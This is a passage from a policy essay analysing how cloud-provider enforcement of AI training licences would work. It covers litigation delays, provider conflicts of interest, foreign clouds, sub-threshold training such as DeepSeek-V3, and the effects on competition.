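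On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

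The California case supports people who trust the courts to restrain such power. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and later rejected the claim that national security gave officials a "blank check". The D.C. Circuit's ruling may matter less for compute than it seems to, because it concerned what the military buys for its own systems, where judges give officials the most freedom. A judge might defer less to an official who stopped a private company's training run, and could review the decision more closely if the statute set criteria and required written reasons.

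But even the fast ruling came 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, or nearly a third of the length of a 90-day training run. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide the case and left the exclusion in force in the meantime. Anthropic survived because it kept its chips and most of its customers. A start-up that lost its only cluster might run out of money before a court ruled.

Retaliation by a less outspoken official would also be harder to detect. Lin could infer it from public posts, but a licensing office could leave an application unanswered. She observed that the Pentagon could enforce its ban quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it. A cloud company with billions of dollars in government work might drop a disfavoured developer after a phone call from an official, and the developer might never learn why.

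The litigation therefore supports both views to some extent, but the delay seems the more serious problem for a developer that cannot work without rented chips. A statute could reduce the delay by making every halt order lapse after a few days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it. The developer would then not have to sue to regain access to the chips.

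## Which developers would provider enforcement fail to reach?

Provider enforcement works best when a developer rents its chips from a separate company that would rather lose a customer than break the law. Few leading developers are in that position. Some own their clusters, and most of the others rent from companies that own part of the developer or depend on it for revenue.

### Who trains on whose machines

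The best public figures are Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in units equal to one H100 chip. They cover all the developers' uses of their chips, including serving users.

| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 | Where the chips are in 2026 | Who would have to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others | Separate companies, including a large shareholder |
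| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's data centres | Its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | Separate companies, including two large shareholders |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | Meta's data centres, plus clusters rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Mostly its parent |
| SpaceX's AI arm | 0.62 million | Mainly SpaceX's two Colossus sites in Memphis | Its parent |

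Company accounts confirm how much the two largest renters depend on other companies. OpenAI's capital spending was only $46 million in the first quarter of 2026, while its purchase commitments, mostly for rented computing, came to about $665 billion (Dina, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, 2026). Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in November (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

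Separate companies supply the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which together account for 48 per cent of the total in the table. If a provider with a large stake in its customer doesn't count as independent, nearly all of Anthropic's share is excluded, because it rented mainly from Amazon and Google. That leaves at most OpenAI's 28 per cent. Microsoft's chips are excluded too, because it received a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If those chips made up half of OpenAI's supply, the independent share would be 14 per cent.

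These figures are rough for frontier training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users, but other developers may divide theirs differently. The estimates also leave out Chinese developers (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Including them would probably lower the share that an American rule could reach.

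In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 site, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On the December figures, the deal would raise the rented share from 48 to 53 per cent. Anthropic also began to set up its own data centres in 2026, which would lower that share.

### Companies that own their clusters

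A law that forbids providers to "sell" or "rent" computing power to an unlicensed developer would not cover Google, Meta and SpaceX when they train models on their own clusters, because no sale or rental takes place. The obvious remedy is to tie the duty to the cluster, as Executive Order 14110 did for reporting. Operators of clusters above a stated speed would have to check for a permit before any large training job started, including their own.

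Such a rule also has to identify the operator, which is becoming harder. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that under a programme called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic also leases equipment through Broadcom, a chip company. The partner, the equipment lessor and Anthropic could each argue that one of the others was the provider. A sensible definition would name whichever company can disconnect the machines from power or from the network. For Anthropic Direct, that would probably be the partner that manages the building, so a company separate from Anthropic could still disconnect the machines.

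The definition closes the loophole for Google but doesn't make the check independent, because the manager who checks the permit and the team that wants to train the model both answer to the same chief executive. Placing a legal duty on a named officer would help a little, because people are more careful with a form when they could go to prison over it.

Independent inspectors would help more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and an AI regulator could do the same at frontier-scale clusters. Placing two inspectors at each of 50 campuses would take 100 people, which is affordable. They could compare the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, with the permits and the readings from an independent power meter. A month-long run on 40,000 chips would be hard to keep out of both the log and the meter readings.

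Giving the run a false label would be easier. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI notes that the systems behind an Instagram feed are large transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. An inspector who saw a big training job labelled "feed ranking" would have to examine the code or data to know whether the label was true. Inspectors at a company's own site could have a legal right to examine these, which a cloud provider usually lacks.

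The engineers on a frontier run would already know what it was training, and any of them could report that the feed-ranking job was really a new language model. California's SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers, but mainly those whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. A compute law would need to cover the technicians who run the cluster too. It could also pay whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. If a company were penalised $10 million a day for breaking a FRONTIER Act order for 90 days, a 10 per cent award would be $90 million.

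Money on that scale might persuade even an engineer who owns a lot of the company's stock. But whistleblowers report what they have already seen, so a tip may arrive when the training run is half finished. Inspection and whistleblowing work reasonably well for Google and Meta because both have large staffs and a lot to lose. They would be much less effective against a small, loyal team with its own cluster.

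### Providers that profit from the developer

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, stakes worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models. Anthropic warned investors that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

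In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The contracts gave the cloud companies a share of the developers' revenue or profits and some rights to be consulted, and they required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff worried that developers would find it costly to switch providers and that the cloud companies would see sensitive technical and business information. The study was about competition, but the same terms matter for safety enforcement because a provider that cuts off its partner loses both a customer and part of its investment.

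Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and $121.3 billion with Google over a little more than seven. Those minimums average about $30 million a day for Amazon and $45 million a day for Google. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for violating an emergency order is $10 million a day, so a provider that expected no other penalty might find it cheaper to disobey.

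Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the chips. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes the company as writing, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Amazon's contract has similar terms. A provider might therefore lose no rent during a short halt, unless a court decided the suspension was a breach of contract. Anthropic can cancel its $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to fix it, so Microsoft has a strong reason to make sure any halt order is valid.

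A long halt is different because a developer with nothing to sell can't pay its bills, and its share price would fall well before that. If news of a halt took 10 per cent off Anthropic's shares, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper, more than four years of fines at $10 million a day. The shares might also fall if the regulator halted the run without Amazon's help. The potential loss therefore gives Amazon more reason to avoid prompting an order than to defy one, which is a bad incentive for a company that is supposed to report warning signs.

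OpenAI's suppliers depend on it more through revenue. Around 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to an analysis of its filings described by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. In July, OpenAI told investors it planned to spend $856 billion on computing, up from the $600 billion it gave in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 per cent that day and Oracle's fell 6 per cent, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Adding It Up*. Shares in other chip and server companies also fell, so the report may not fully explain the drops. Still, cutting off a customer would hurt a provider whose share price reacts to that customer's sales figures.

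Some providers might instead be too eager to enforce the rules. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and trains a competing model, and Anthropic warns that cloud companies may put their own computing needs first. A provider with discretion over enforcement could use a doubtful permit as an excuse to take back scarce chips. This is another reason to let the regulator make the decision and give the provider a deadline for carrying it out.

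Congress could also license the providers. An operator would need a licence to run frontier-scale clusters, and would risk losing it by serving a barred developer. That threat is credible against a company that only rents out AI chips, but much less so against Amazon, because no regulator would shut down Amazon's data centres while hospitals and banks were using them. A narrower penalty would work better, such as barring a provider from signing new frontier contracts for six months. This would not affect ordinary customers, and it would send business to the provider's competitors.

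Separating ownership is the most drastic remedy. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic already carry no votes, which limits their control but not their financial interest. A blind trust wouldn't help, because Amazon would still know what it owned. If Amazon were forced to sell, it would need years to do so without driving down the price, since its stake is worth about twice the $81.3 billion that the whole share offering raised. After the sale, it would no longer lose money when Anthropic's shares fell, but it would still have $110 billion of business with the company. Similarly, splitting Google's data centres from DeepMind would create two companies that needed each other about as much as Amazon and Anthropic do now.

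It seems more practical to accept the conflict of interest and leave little to the judgement of a provider that has invested in a developer. Such a provider can check a register or follow a signed order as accurately as any other, but its judgement about suspicious behaviour deserves less trust. Regulators should also expect one reluctant provider to weaken enforcement by the others. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to chips at several cloud companies, so if only Amazon refused service, a training run might slow down but not stop.

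### Foreign providers and smaller clouds

A developer that cannot get a licence in the United States could rent chips in another country. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers in the table used less than half of them. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take 38,000 H100s, about a quarter of one per cent of the world total.

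Most of those chips are where an American rule could reach them. About three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset, which covered only part of the world's AI clusters, was in the United States, and 15 per cent was in China. OpenAI could not move abroad quickly, because nobody there has 1.7 million spare chips, but a newcomer that needed 38,000 might find them in Europe, the Gulf or South-East Asia.

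American law could reach some developers that use data centres abroad. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a large data centre that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. A duty limited to clusters in the United States would not apply there, but one that bound American companies wherever they operate would cover Oracle. If G42 ran the site alone, neither version would apply, and the US government would have to rely on conditions on the sale of the chips.

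Foreign customers of American clouds currently face little checking. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Amazon's cloud to access Nvidia chips that it could not lawfully have bought. Reuters journalists discovered this by reading Chinese procurement documents, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet, but the Senate was still considering it as of spring 2026. The act would cover customers like the university, but not a developer that left American clouds altogether.

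Heim and colleagues think provider enforcement depends on several countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest. The countries with large clusters could agree that their providers would check for a permit before renting out frontier-scale capacity, and would refuse any developer barred by another member country. There is a precedent in banking, where the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

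Such an agreement needs fewer members than the banking rules because so few countries have enough chips, but countries that stay out pose a harder problem. A country that hosted unlicensed developers would gain investment and perhaps a frontier laboratory, and China has its own clouds and makes its own chips. Foreign governments may also hesitate to buy from American clouds that report on their customers to the US government, a drawback that Heim and colleagues acknowledge. Common rules among allies could plausibly stop a start-up from looking for a provider with looser rules, but they would not reach a Chinese developer that trained its models in China.

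Smaller clouds inside the United States are an easier problem. At the end of 2025, companies other than the five largest owners held 29 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or 5.8 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by then. That would be enough for about 150 clusters of 38,000 chips, but many of the chips are abroad, already in use or scattered over small sites.

A law could cover small providers by basing the trigger on the size of the customer's cluster rather than the size of the provider. Checking a register takes minutes, so even a provider with no compliance department could do it. A bigger worry is that small providers may be unwilling to enforce the rules. Cape Fear Advisors estimates AI labs' commitments to Nscale, a young British cloud company, at 3,133 times its annual revenue. A company in that position might not survive refusing its one big customer.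 Random inspections would matter most for providers like this, as would a rule letting them end a contract without paying damages when the customer's licence lapses.

### Training below the threshold

All the remedies so far assume that dangerous models need enormous clusters. The best-known counterexample is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 37 billion weights active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token:

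6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a thirtieth of the computing power set by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. It used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. An American scheme with that threshold would have missed DeepSeek for three separate reasons, because the company was abroad, used its own cluster and did a training run that was too small.

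The compute used in V3's final run excludes earlier experiments, so it understates the total needed to reach that level. DeepSeek also benefited from other companies' published methods. Its success is therefore better evidence that followers can catch up with little compute than that anyone can reach the frontier first on 2,048 chips. But Anthropic has said that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that leaders can stay below the threshold too.

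The gap grows as training methods improve. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and a developer could do it in 90 days on about 4,750 H100s. The estimate used models up to 2023, and progress may have been faster since.

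Training spread over many small sites is less of a threat to enforcement for now. The 72-billion-parameter model that Rahman reported in 2026 is large for this kind of training. At six operations per weight for each token, its developers would have needed about 230 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Meta used under 16 trillion for its largest Llama 3 model. Spread-out training matters more if the threshold is lower, because a rule on large clusters wouldn't cover hundreds of small ones. The duty would then have to fall on the developer who coordinates the run, and no provider could stop it alone.

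Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace with better training methods. The European Union already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though its duties fall on the developer. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered V3 if DeepSeek had trained it on a rented American cluster, but it would also cover many harmless projects. Regulators could also license developers based on their total computing power or research spending, regardless of the size of any single training run. That would reliably catch OpenAI and Anthropic but miss the next company that, like DeepSeek, trains a capable model with relatively little computing power.

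### Would the duties favour the largest companies?

Critics of licensing worry that only the largest companies can afford to comply. Heim and colleagues reply that the effect on competition should be limited, because the duties would apply only to providers with very large clusters and to customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Their argument holds up arithmetically at the usual threshold but not at much lower ones. Suppose getting a permit and passing the provider's checks costs a developer $1 million, and an H100 rents for between $2.40 and $5 an hour.

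| Threshold (operations) | H100s for 90 days | Rent for the run | $1 million as a share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 38,000 | $200–410 million | 0.2–0.5% |
| 10^25 | 3,800 | $20–41 million | 2–5% |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 1,250 | $6.5–14 million | 7–15% |

A company that can spend $200 million on one training run can easily afford the fee. If the threshold were low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3, the same paperwork would be a real burden on a start-up or a university. The reply to the competition worry therefore holds only if the threshold is high, which exempts cheap models. One compromise is to have lighter rules for smaller runs, in which the provider only identifies the customer and the developer registers, and to require permits only for the largest runs.

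The effect on providers is harder to dismiss. Amazon can spread the cost of a compliance team over far more customers than a new cloud company can, and a nervous developer may prefer a provider that regulators already know. Large providers such as Amazon could also learn from the checks, before anyone else, when a competitor planned to train and on how many chips. Cloud companies already see some of this information, and Anthropic told investors that they could use it to compete with Anthropic. They would learn little more from a register that returned only a yes or no, but a lot more if they had to review customers' plans.

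Customer checks are compatible with competition. Asad Ramzanali, whose essay prompted the discussion in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for both more competition among cloud companies and know-your-customer rules. The government could run the register at its own expense and publish free software for checking it, which would remove most of the advantage large companies have in carrying out the checks.
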